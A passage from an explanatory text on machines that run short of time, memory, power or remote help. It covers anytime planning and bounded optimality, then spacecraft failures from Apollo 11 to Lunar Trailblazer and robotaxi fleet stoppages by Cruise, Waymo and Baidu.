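The robot's profile probably comes from past trips, and today's street may be different. In a complicated street, the planner might improve its route three times more slowly, with *t*/15 in place of *t*/5. The robot should then plan for 20.8 seconds, so it loses about 3 seconds by stopping at 12.4. In a very simple street, where the planner works five times faster, the robot should stop after 4.1 seconds, so it wastes about 7 seconds by continuing to 12.4.

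These losses are small because the robot stops planning at a fixed time. Using the profile to decide when to stop as planning proceeds can be riskier. Suppose the robot uses its current best detour to predict how much time another second of planning will save. Under the original profile, the prediction is (current detour − 120) ÷ 5, so the robot stops planning once it has a detour of 125 seconds or less. If the roadworks are so extensive that no detour takes less than 150 seconds, the predicted saving never falls below 6 seconds per second of planning, and the robot will stand there planning indefinitely without triggering its watchdog timer.

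The 125-second threshold is in effect an aspiration level. Lowering that level when the search goes badly, as Simon suggested, would fix the problem. The robot could accept its best detour after, say, five seconds without improvement. A fixed upper limit on planning time would also work and be simpler to test.

### Bounded optimality

A perfect controller would choose the best computation at every moment, but choosing it also takes time. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) avoids this problem by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a better average result over the situations the machine is likely to meet.

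In their chess example, a program that searches every line of play to the end will find the best move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose when its clock runs out. A bounded-optimal program scores the most points possible on a given computer under tournament rules, even if many of its moves are imperfect. At least one such program must exist, because the computer's memory can hold only finitely many programs.

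By this standard, the delivery robot has not necessarily made a mistake if it stops thinking after 12.4 seconds and misses a shortcut it would have found at 13. Its stopping rule may still be the best one available. The time a program spends deciding how long to think also counts against its score, so it needs no further layer of reasoning to control that time.

Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best for simple machines that choose among a fixed set of methods. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the highest-quality method that finishes in time. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the machine should run the method whose result is worth the most after that reduction.

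In one of their examples, the deadline is uncertain. The machine must act when it receives a signal, which is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The 7-second method alone averages only 0.21, because the deadline comes first 70% of the time. The 5-second method averages 0.25. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one also averages 0.25, but it cuts the chance of having no answer from 50% to 20%, which would matter a great deal if having no answer were dangerous.

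Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences on a simulated mail-sorting machine, which had to read each address before the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

They also found a program for machines whose designers don't know when deadlines are likely to fall. It runs the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Whenever the signal comes, the program has finished a method designed for at least a quarter of the elapsed time. On a computer four times as fast, it therefore does at least as well as a program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. Both results depend on the signal, and Russell and Subramanian set aside deadlines that arrive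 without warning, which they compare to "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Losing a link can be such a deadline if the machine still needed an answer from its operator.

Finding the best program is much harder than defining it. An 8-megabyte memory can hold any of about 2^67,000,000 programs, too many for any designer to compare. Sanmay Das, who supports bounded optimality as a goal, points out that designing such an agent is itself intractable and that it isn't obvious which situations the designer should expect. A robot designed for quiet suburbs may be far from optimal in a city centre. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their proofs cover only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality may not be achievable for more complex ones.

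### Objections to the theory

The most familiar objection is that deliberating about deliberation also takes time. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes the ideal choice of computations as intractable and trains a program to approximate it. Designers can also do most of the calculation in advance. The delivery robot needs only a clock and the number 12.4, which someone can calculate before it leaves the depot. If a machine has to check its progress as it goes, the checks take time too, and *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a method that accounts for this. Dean and Boddy assume that the time spent dividing up the thinking time is negligible. They consider this reasonable for a small number of events, but a machine tracking hundreds of objects might need to allow for that time.

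A more serious difficulty is that the machine needs a profile for the situation it is actually in. Simon's main argument was that a chooser doesn't generally know the costs of searching, and a machine in an unfamiliar street has the same problem. One reply is to keep separate profiles for recognisable situations, such as simple and complicated streets, and to correct them from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with high probability, the resulting loss is at most

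ε + 2ε_q

Here ε is how far the learned methods fall short of the best ones, and ε_q is the error in estimating their quality. If these are 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.08. Moderate errors therefore cause only a limited loss, but the proof assumes that the running times and the pattern of deadlines are already known. It also assumes that new situations resemble the ones in training, so the guarantee does not extend to a street unlike any the robot has seen.

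The world may also change while the machine thinks. Dean and Boddy note that an answer can then lose value with further computation, because the observations behind it are getting older. They suggest making the profile depend on the age of the observations as well as on computing time.

Anytime algorithms, like imprecise computation, do not help with tasks that have no useful partial result, and a half-completed database change may even be worse than none. The usual way to make stopping safe is to keep a default action ready or to run a quick, crude method first. For a database change, the software can save a copy of the data before it starts and restore it if time runs out. Dean and Boddy accept that all-or-nothing methods work well when the available time hardly varies, but they expect anytime algorithms to do better in most planning problems.

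### What an agent needs in order to stop well

An agent needs an estimate of the time, energy or tokens the remaining work will take, an interim result it can use if the work ends early, and a rule for when to stop. If any of these is missing, the other two may be of little use.

Suppose a software agent has repaired most of a program and has 30,000 tokens left from a budget of 100,000. It needs 10,000 to write its report, which leaves 20,000 for the next repair. It expects that repair to take between 15,000 and 25,000, so it may not finish. Trying is reasonable if the agent has saved the last working version, will abandon the repair when 10,000 tokens remain, and can restore the saved version using hardly any of them. Without a saved version, the agent could use up the tokens reserved for its report and leave the program worse than before. If it had estimated only 5,000 tokens for the repair,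 it might not have saved a copy. Researchers have begun to measure how well language-model agents make such estimates.

The harm from a delay is often far from proportional to its length. A drone with plenty of charge loses little by hovering for another ten seconds to improve its route, but once it reaches the point where it should turn back, every further second uses up reserve charge.

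## Investigations of spacecraft that ran short of time, memory or power

Engineers can't physically inspect a failed spacecraft, so they have to work out what went wrong from the data it sent, when its signals stopped, and tests on a duplicate on the ground. A few investigations are detailed enough to follow a shortage from its trigger to the repair. Apollo 11 and Mars Pathfinder ran short of processor time, the Mars rover Spirit ran short of memory, and the rover Opportunity and the Moon probe Lunar Trailblazer ran short of power.

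### Apollo 11: slightly too much work

On 20 July 1969, about five minutes into the final descent to the Moon, the guidance computer in Apollo 11's lunar module raised an alarm with the code 1202. It raised four more alarms before touchdown. Eyles (2004), who helped write the landing software at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, traces the alarms in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* to a radar that the crew did not need for the landing.

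Each job had a priority, and a job interrupted by a more urgent one needed somewhere to keep its intermediate results. The computer therefore had eight small storage areas, called core sets, and five larger ones, called VAC areas, for jobs that did vector arithmetic. A job kept its storage until it finished.

Every two seconds, the software read the accelerometers and started a long job called SERVICER, which updated the spacecraft's position and speed, calculated the steering, set the throttle and refreshed the displays. SERVICER had the lowest priority of the landing jobs because it took so long.

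The programmers had left some processor time free, over 15% of each two-second period early in the descent. This margin fell to about 13% when the landing radar began supplying data, and to 10% or less when the astronaut Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display that compared the radar's altitude with the computer's.

The trigger was a different radar, meant for finding the command module in orbit after the crew left the Moon. The crew kept it on during the landing so it would be warm if they had to abort. Its antenna angles reached the computer through electronics that relied on two alternating voltages. A specification written years earlier required these voltages to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in step. On Apollo 11 they were out of step by close to the worst possible amount, and the electronics sent the computer an almost constant stream of meaningless corrections,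 up to 6,400 a second for each of two angles. Each correction took 11.7 microseconds, so at the full rate they used 15% of the processor's time. Eyles and his colleagues conservatively put the loss at about 13%.

The computer lost 13% of its time but had a margin of only 10%, so it was short by about 60 ms in every two seconds. As the theory of fixed priorities predicts, the whole shortfall fell on the lowest-priority job, SERVICER, even though it steered the spacecraft. Each run of SERVICER was still unfinished when the next one started, so the new run took another core set and another VAC area. Soon the operating system had no storage left for the next job. It raised alarm 1202 if it had run out of core sets and 1201 if it had run out of VAC areas, and then restarted the software.

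The landing continued because of a feature that the programmers had added for another purpose. About a year earlier, they had been asked to make the software survive the computer being switched off and on during a landing. They made each vital job record its progress at safe points, so that it could resume from the last one after a restart. If several copies of a job were waiting, only the newest resumed. The restart dropped any jobs that weren't vital.

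*Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory to NASA two weeks after the Apollo 11 landing, puts the first two alarms at 316 and 356 seconds after the descent began. Each restart cleared the unfinished copies of SERVICER and removed Aldrin's extra display, which had used up part of the margin. After the second alarm, Aldrin remarked that the alarms seemed to come up when he had that display on.

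The same remedy did not work later in the descent, when the software also had to let the crew choose a different landing site. The vital jobs alone now left a margin of less than 10%. Restarting cleared the queue but could not reduce the load, and alarms came at 552, 578 and 594 seconds. Then Neil Armstrong saw that the spacecraft was heading for a rocky crater and took manual control of its attitude, which happened to reduce the computer's load. The alarms stopped, and he landed about two and a half minutes later.

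Mission control in Houston had to decide whether to continue the landing before it knew what had caused the alarm. The crew could see a warning light and, after typing a request, a four-digit code. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, had recently taken part in a review that classed the 1202 alarm as safe unless it came too often or the spacecraft went off course. With advice from two specialists in a back room, he answered "go", and the crew heard the decision half a minute after the alarm. The programmers at MIT realised that something was using up processor time but did not know what. The alarms also distracted the crew. Armstrong said afterwards that he had spent most of this period looking inside the cockpit instead of studying the landing site.

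George Silver, an expert on the guidance system, was watching on television at home. He remembered a test of an earlier lunar module in which the same radar connection had flooded the computer's counters. After colleagues analyzed the problem further, he reached MIT's representatives in Houston less than an hour before the crew were due to lift off from the Moon. The crew set the radar's switch to a harmless position for the ascent. For later missions, NASA changed the landing checklist and the programmers made the software silence the counters.

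They also found a more dangerous failure, in which the overload was intermittent and an unfinished SERVICER could resume later and issue old steering commands. From Apollo 13 onwards, the software could drop a whole SERVICER job to catch up. The programmers also developed a version that stretched the two-second period when necessary, and it tolerated very high overloads in simulation. This version never flew because NASA had few landings left and did not want major changes to software that worked.

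### Mars Pathfinder: an urgent task behind an unimportant one

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and its computer later began to reset completely. One urgent task was late because it had to wait for a lock, a marker that only one task can hold at a time, which prevents two tasks from changing the same data at once. Unlike Apollo's processor, Pathfinder's was not overloaded and had some idle time in its normal cycle.

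Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, describes the fault from the inside, since he led the spacecraft's software team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's robotic missions. The computer exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. A scheduling task, with almost the highest priority on the computer, set up each exchange. A distribution task, ranked just below it and the landing software, handed out the results. It had to finish before the scheduling task ran again, and the scheduling task checked that it had. The task that handled the weather instruments had a low priority. The failure went like this:

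1. The weather task took a lock on a list that the operating system uses when tasks wait for messages.
2. Several medium-priority tasks became ready and interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task woke, interrupted the medium-priority tasks and tried to send new data to the weather task. It needed the same lock, so it had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks carried on. They outranked the weather task, so it could not run and could not release the lock.
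5. The scheduling task woke, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

This is priority inversion. The distribution task was waiting for the weather task and for every medium-priority task, though none of the medium-priority tasks needed the lock. If the weather task needed 1 ms more to release the lock and the medium-priority tasks had 50 ms of work (the numbers are invented), the distribution task would wait 51 ms instead of 1 ms. Liu and Layland's 1973 guarantee does not cover such waits.

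The fix, priority inheritance, gives a task that holds a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would briefly outrank the medium-priority tasks, finish its 1 ms of work, release the lock and return to its usual priority. The urgent task would then wait only as long as the weather task needed the lock, even though the computer would be no faster.

A reset cancelled the rest of the day's commands, which the team could not finish until the next day, but data already collected was preserved. To find the cause, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on a laboratory duplicate of the spacecraft, while a tool built into the software recorded which task was running and what it was waiting for. Pathfinder carried this tool too, but on Mars it would have produced more data than the spacecraft could send to Earth. The fault appeared on the duplicate in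 less than 18 hours, and the recording clearly showed the inversion.

The repair changed one setting, but that setting governed every lock of that kind, so the team had to check that the change would not cause trouble elsewhere. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, had left priority inheritance off to make the system faster. Its engineers concluded that switching it on would slow the system only slightly, and JPL tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

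JPL had seen the reset before the landing but could not reproduce it, and the team gave priority to the landing software. Tests had covered the highest data rates the team expected, but the actual rates on Mars were higher. In *Priority Inversion*, a magazine version of his account, Reeves defends the decision to put the landing software first on the grounds that the spacecraft could recover from a reset. His case is good, because the team had tested repeated resets during entry through the Martian atmosphere, and the fault reduced observing time but did not destroy the spacecraft.

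Many people know a different version from *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, Jones's (1997) summary of a conference talk by David Wilner of Wind River, which spread widely by email. Jones describes the priority inversion and the fix correctly, but mentions a single medium-priority task, which handles communications, where Reeves describes several. Jones also reports that data was lost with each reset, and that the engineers made the repair by typing a short program into a debugging feature they had "fortuitously" left on. According to Reeves, the debugging tools were there by design and the team used its normal procedure for sending software changes. He takes some of the blame for the confusion because he had briefed Wilner without being able to find his notes.

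Jones also says that a watchdog timer triggered Mars Pathfinder's resets, but it was the scheduling task that detected the fault, by checking whether a particular result was ready by its deadline. An ordinary watchdog timer might have missed the fault because much of the software was still running. Jones says the trouble started a few days into the mission, while the introduction to *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* dates it to 27 September, almost three months after the landing.

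### Spirit: deleted files that still used memory

The Mars rover Spirit landed on 4 January 2004 and worked almost perfectly for 17 Martian days, each 24 hours and 37 minutes long. On day 18, its signal cut out during a transmission. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, traces the chain of causes back to the way commercial software handled deleted files.

Spirit kept its photographs and measurements as files in 224 megabytes of flash memory, which holds data without power. To find files quickly, the software also kept an index of them in working memory. Deleting a file freed its space in flash memory but not its entry in the index. The size of the index therefore depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held, and many folders still contained files from the flight to Mars.

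Two wrong settings made this dangerous. The first let the index, which began with 256 kilobytes of working memory, take further blocks of 256 kilobytes until it had used all the free memory, normally more than four megabytes. It should have had a fixed limit. The second made the memory software suspend a task that requested memory when no more was available. The software should have rejected the request, so that only the attempt to save a file would fail.

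On day 18, a test of a mirror motor created many new files, and the index ran out of room. A health check detected that a task had been suspended and restarted the computer. But every restart rebuilt the index from flash memory and used up the working memory again, so the next attempt to create a file failed in the same way. By the next day, the rover was restarting continuously. The designers had built in pauses of 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour between restarts to give people on Earth a chance to send commands.

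The fallback state depended on the part of the software that had failed. The suspended task held the lock on the file system, and the software that switched the rover off for the night had to wait for that lock. The wait had no time limit, so the computer stayed on all night and drained the battery.

The operations team on Earth saw none of this directly. They first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia, then suspected the antenna. They began commanding the rover to send "beeps", short radio signals that carry no data, because whether a beep arrived at a given time would rule out some explanations. Most of the confusing observations made sense afterwards.

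| Day | What the team observed | What was happening on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | The signal stopped 14 minutes early | The computer restarted for the first time |
| 18 | Beeps arrived, but longer transmissions failed | A beep did not require a new file, while a normal transmission did |
| 19 | An orbiter received a signal without data for 2 minutes 20 seconds | A restart came before any data reached the radio |
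| 20 | The same data arrived over and over | The task that supplied new data was waiting for the lock, so the radio repeated the old data |
| 20 | A beep arrived 50 minutes after a command to shut down | The shutdown was waiting for the lock, and the rover was still on |

On day 20, the rover finally sent data showing many restarts, high temperatures and a low battery. It sent current readings but nothing from flash memory, which suggested a problem with the file system. The software could not stop the batteries from draining, but that night a separate hardware circuit disconnected them before they were completely empty. The rover started up again the next morning when sunlight reached its panels.

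The team then used a command called crippled mode, which engineers had first thought of for Pathfinder. It made the software ignore the flash memory and start with a small, empty file system in working memory. The hardware handled the command directly, so it worked even when the software was malfunctioning. The team then told the rover to shut down for 24 hours and asked for two beeps. Neither arrived, which meant the shutdown had worked.

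Crippled mode lasted only until the power went off, so for days the team had to send the command again every morning. On day 27 they deleted files and folders left over from the flight. The rover then started normally and the restarts stopped, which confirmed the diagnosis fairly directly. The team later erased and rebuilt the flash file system in case the restarts had corrupted it, and science resumed on day 33. NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, also attributes the failure to incorrect settings in two pieces of operating-system software.

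Spirit ran out of working memory. The files in its flash memory contributed to this, but an operator watching only the free space in flash memory would have had no warning. News reports during the recovery were less exact, and Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) said the flash memory was thought to have become too full of files.

The rover had been sending figures for free working memory since launch, but the usual analysis tools did not read their format, few people knew they existed, and nobody looked at them until the failure. Data from one rehearsal on Earth also showed free memory falling. The rehearsals never ran out of memory because they started with fewer files than the real rover had and were too short. Reeves and Neilson say a rehearsal of more than 11 days would have been impractical with only three years between the first concept and the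 launch.

In April 2004, JPL sent new software that removed deleted files from the index at each start, entered crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts, and limited how long a shutdown would wait. Operators also agreed to stop all scientific and engineering work if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. Reeves and Neilson consider a fixed limit on the index the correct design, but JPL did not add one because nobody knew how the rest of the software would behave once the index reached it. Finding out would have taken a long test programme, and the rover had a limited life.

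### Opportunity and Lunar Trailblazer: two kinds of power failure

Opportunity, Spirit's twin, had run on sunlight for more than 14 years when a dust storm spread around Mars in June 2018. The Planetary Society's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report* gives the rover's power on 1 June as about 645 watt-hours. Scientific American's *Lost Opportunity* gives 22 watt-hours for 10 June and 300 as the normal figure. WRAL's *My battery is low and it's getting dark* reports 21 watt-hours, a fall of 97% since the storm began, which fits a starting point of 645 much better than 300. The dust was at least twice as opaque as in the 2007 storm, which also encircled the planet and which Opportunity survived.

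Engineers tried to contact the Opportunity rover on 12 June and got no response. JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) says they assumed its batteries had fallen below 24 volts, causing the rover to switch off everything but a clock. The clock would wake the computer from time to time to check the charge, and the computer would go back to sleep if the charge was still too low.

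This is a sensible fallback state for a solar-powered machine, but only if the machine survives until the sunlight returns. The heaters were off too, and the Martian cold can crack soldered joints. *Mars Rover Opportunity Is Dead After Record-Breaking 15 Years on Red Planet* reports the team's later view that the rover had probably also lost track of the time and triggered the timer that detects a long silence from Earth. The sky began to clear in late July. NASA sent commands and listened for months, then declared the mission over on 13 February 2019. The famous words "my battery is low and it's getting dark" are a paraphrase by people close to the programme. The last transmission was a set of measurements and a dark picture of the Sun.

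Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million spacecraft built to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and stopped communicating the next day. JPL's official announcement, *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends*, said only that the solar panels had not faced the Sun properly and that the batteries had run down. NPR (2026) obtained the NASA review board's findings through a freedom of information request and reported that the software had pointed the panels 180 degrees away from the Sun.

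NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) shows why the operators could not correct the direction of the solar panels in time. A number in the pointing software had the wrong sign because the programmers had defined the direction of rotation opposite to that of the motors. The operators discovered the error and turned the panels, but they did not change the setting in the spacecraft's permanent memory, so every reset pointed the panels away from the Sun again.

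The spacecraft reset several times. The software that protected the electronics from high voltage had too low a limit, so it kept responding to a fault that did not exist. Its response also contained a command that the flight software could not carry out properly, and two sets of instructions ran at the same time. An unreliable connection between the main computer and the power system also caused the power to reset.

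The resets also left the radio with the wrong settings. For four hours the team could detect the spacecraft's signal but could not send commands or receive data, although they had commands ready to turn the panels and correct the voltage limit. The third time the radio came on after a reset, its settings were right, but within five minutes the battery was too low to keep it running.

The review board judged that the team could have recovered from any one of these faults given enough time, but the battery limited how much time they had, and they used some of it badly. The board believed a power specialist who looked at the battery readings before the first loss of contact would have seen a serious problem, but the specialists on call weren't there when the signal disappeared at about 4:30 in the morning. Nobody was clearly in charge of the response, and some staff worked shifts of more than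 24 hours. To save money, the project had left out some telemetry, including a count of the commands received, so the operators were sometimes unsure what state the spacecraft was in.

A test on the ground should have caught the pointing error. Engineers checked which way each motor turned, and somebody wrote a note that the two panels rotated in opposite directions. Someone else closed the note, commenting that the software allowed for this, but the team never tested the panels with the final software. A power specialist had also worked out the right voltage limit, but it never reached the flight software.

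Both spacecraft ended with empty batteries, but preventing the two failures would have required different precautions. Opportunity would have needed a larger reserve or a way to keep warm for months with hardly any sunlight. Lunar Trailblazer needed a correct sign and a radio that restarted with the right settings. A larger battery would have helped it mainly by giving the team more time to find the errors.

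### How much five cases can establish

Some of these causes are more certain than others. JPL reproduced Pathfinder's fault on a duplicate and stopped Spirit's restarts by deleting files, so there is little doubt about either. For Lunar Trailblazer, the review board had only partial data and describes some of the resets as suspected. Accounts of Opportunity's last weeks are almost entirely inference, since it sent nothing after 10 June.

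People who had worked on the software wrote most of the accounts of Apollo 11, Pathfinder and Spirit. They knew details that no outsider could recover, but they were also judging their own decisions. The Lunar Trailblazer board, which interviewed more than 50 people, criticized management much more harshly. Its independence may explain this as much as any difference between the projects.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers had recorded Apollo's voltage problem during tests of an earlier spacecraft, JPL had seen Pathfinder reset, Spirit's memory figures were available, and Lunar Trailblazer's power supply had reset during testing. Nobody has counted the unexplained resets and odd readings on missions that went well, so these cases don't show that projects should investigate every such warning. Reeves and Neilson blame tight schedules, as does NASA, but without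 figures for successful missions that were equally rushed, it is hard to say how much difference the schedules made.

Even a careful investigation can settle on the wrong cause if two faults occur together. Apollo 11's engine throttle was barely stable during the landing, for reasons unconnected with the 1202 alarms. The specification gave an outdated figure for how quickly the engine responded, and Eyles had corrected for only part of the specified delay. A colleague's later analysis showed that the full correction would have made the thrust swing wildly. Eyles thinks the crew would then have had to abort, and that mission control would naturally have blamed the alarms. He invites someone with no personal stake to check the mathematics.

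Five well-known failures in 56 years cannot show how often shortages occur, even in spacecraft. These spacecraft also had far more help than most autonomous machines. They sent detailed measurements back to Earth, some had duplicates on the ground, and teams of specialists could spend days on a single fault. A company with hundreds of delivery robots will rarely investigate one breakdown so thoroughly.

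## Fleet incidents: robotaxis that stopped when connection or human help ran short

A robotaxi company may run hundreds of nearly identical driverless cars in one city. The cars share software, mobile networks and a small group of remote assistants, so one event can stop many of them at once. This happened to Cruise in San Francisco in August 2023, to Waymo in the same city in December 2025, and to the Chinese company Baidu in Wuhan in March 2026. The evidence comes mostly from company statements, public hearings and passengers, and is less complete than the evidence from the spacecraft investigations.

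### Cruise: a festival four miles away

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. The next night, several Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood with their hazard lights on. InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed* reports that up to 10 cars blocked the street for about 20 minutes. A visitor told NBC Bay Area that she saw about ten driverless cars jammed together, though some of them may only have been stuck behind the others.

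Cruise blamed a large music festival, which it said had "posed wireless bandwidth constraints causing delayed connectivity to our vehicles". A Cruise manager wrote to Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, that as she understood it, the festival had affected mobile connections and the ability of remote advisers to route cars. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* quotes her message.

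The festival was in Golden Gate Park, about four miles from North Beach. A mobile mast in a city usually has a much shorter range, so a crowd in the park would not by itself overload the masts in North Beach. The congestion could have spread through equipment that many masts share, or Cruise's advisers could have been busy with cars nearer the park. Cruise's two statements don't establish whether either of these happened, and neither includes network measurements.

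Cruise may also have been short of field staff, though the evidence is one unverified post reproduced by SFist (2023). The poster, who listens to emergency radio, claimed to have heard that all of Cruise's field staff were busy, so help for North Beach would be late.

The regulator's approval contains nothing about the cause because it was issued a day too early. The city opposed the approval, and San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to suspend Cruise's expansion until the commission had decided whether to rehear the case. The expansion had no limits on area, hours or fleet size.

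### Waymo: too many requests for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes the software first requests a remote assistant's confirmation that it is safe to cross, and the car waits at the junction until someone answers.

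According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for the next few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

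A few days after the blackout, Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was only now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stopped. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative told the commission that the number was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes during which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

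This figure counts stops, although the county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a later hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help. A stop of two minutes also counts the same as a stop of two hours, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

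More than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, Waymo's cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each one.

At least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters found cars in their way at two fires, including the substation fire. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing on 2 March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a supervisor compared this with the 30 seconds that state law requires. The mayor got through faster by calling Waymo's chief executive, as he recounts in Axios' *Power outage shows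 the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's witnesses said the company didn't suspend the service sooner because PG&E had been too optimistic about when the power would return and because Waymo wanted passengers to finish their trips. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, as accepting that "we did not perform well".

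Since then, Waymo has added an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals, according to a Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). While reviewing a later request from Waymo, the commission's staff asked the company for more information on rider safety during operational disruptions. Waymo supplied it in May 2026, according to Huneycutt (2026), who manages the commission's transport licensing branch.

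Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right in that nobody has pointed to a bug, and the cars requested confirmation and waited as Waymo intended. But the software determines when to request confirmation, and Waymo had not revised that part as the fleet grew, so the two kinds of failure are not clearly separate. Waymo's remedies include both software and operational changes.

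iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* reports that Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could also disable the mobile network. The new blackout notice and an assistant's answer both have to reach the cars by radio. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars could not have received any help if the blackout had cut all wireless communication.

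### Baidu: a hundred cars and no published cause

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that driverless cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Early the next morning, the police preliminarily blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were involved.

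One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped on an elevated ring road. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that lorries were passing on both sides and that the emergency button brought no help at first. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason, Lu told Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The car eventually drove itself to the side of the road, so a broken sensor or motor is an unlikely explanation for its stop.

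The two main theories about the cause are a lost connection to Baidu's central computers and a flaw in the algorithms. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought it was probably a lost connection, while analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected either one. By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, was presenting the lost connection as fact without naming a source.

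The other theory is that Baidu's own engineers were to blame. The Taiwanese site NOWnews, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported in *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* that a preliminary inquiry had reached this conclusion. The engineers had supposedly ordered moving cars to stop, without authorisation, to collect data. NOWnews added that a final report was due by the end of May.

Lu's experience fits both theories, since the car could have moved off when its connection returned or when somebody withdrew the command. Customer service staff also blamed the network, but they may not have known the cause. If a command stopped the cars, lost connectivity was not the cause, and the only shortage was in the help passengers needed afterwards.

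Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A city transport official had promised in April to publish the findings, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not explained the failure or said what it had changed. "System failure" is the only explanation from an official source, and a cloud failure remains an unconfirmed theory.

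In April, after Baidu's outage, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. This comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, which The Straits Times published as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A nationwide safety review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually. On 21 July, Momenta announced a permit for road tests in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. In late October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026), so the freeze is over in at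 least some cities.

### How a queue for human help grows

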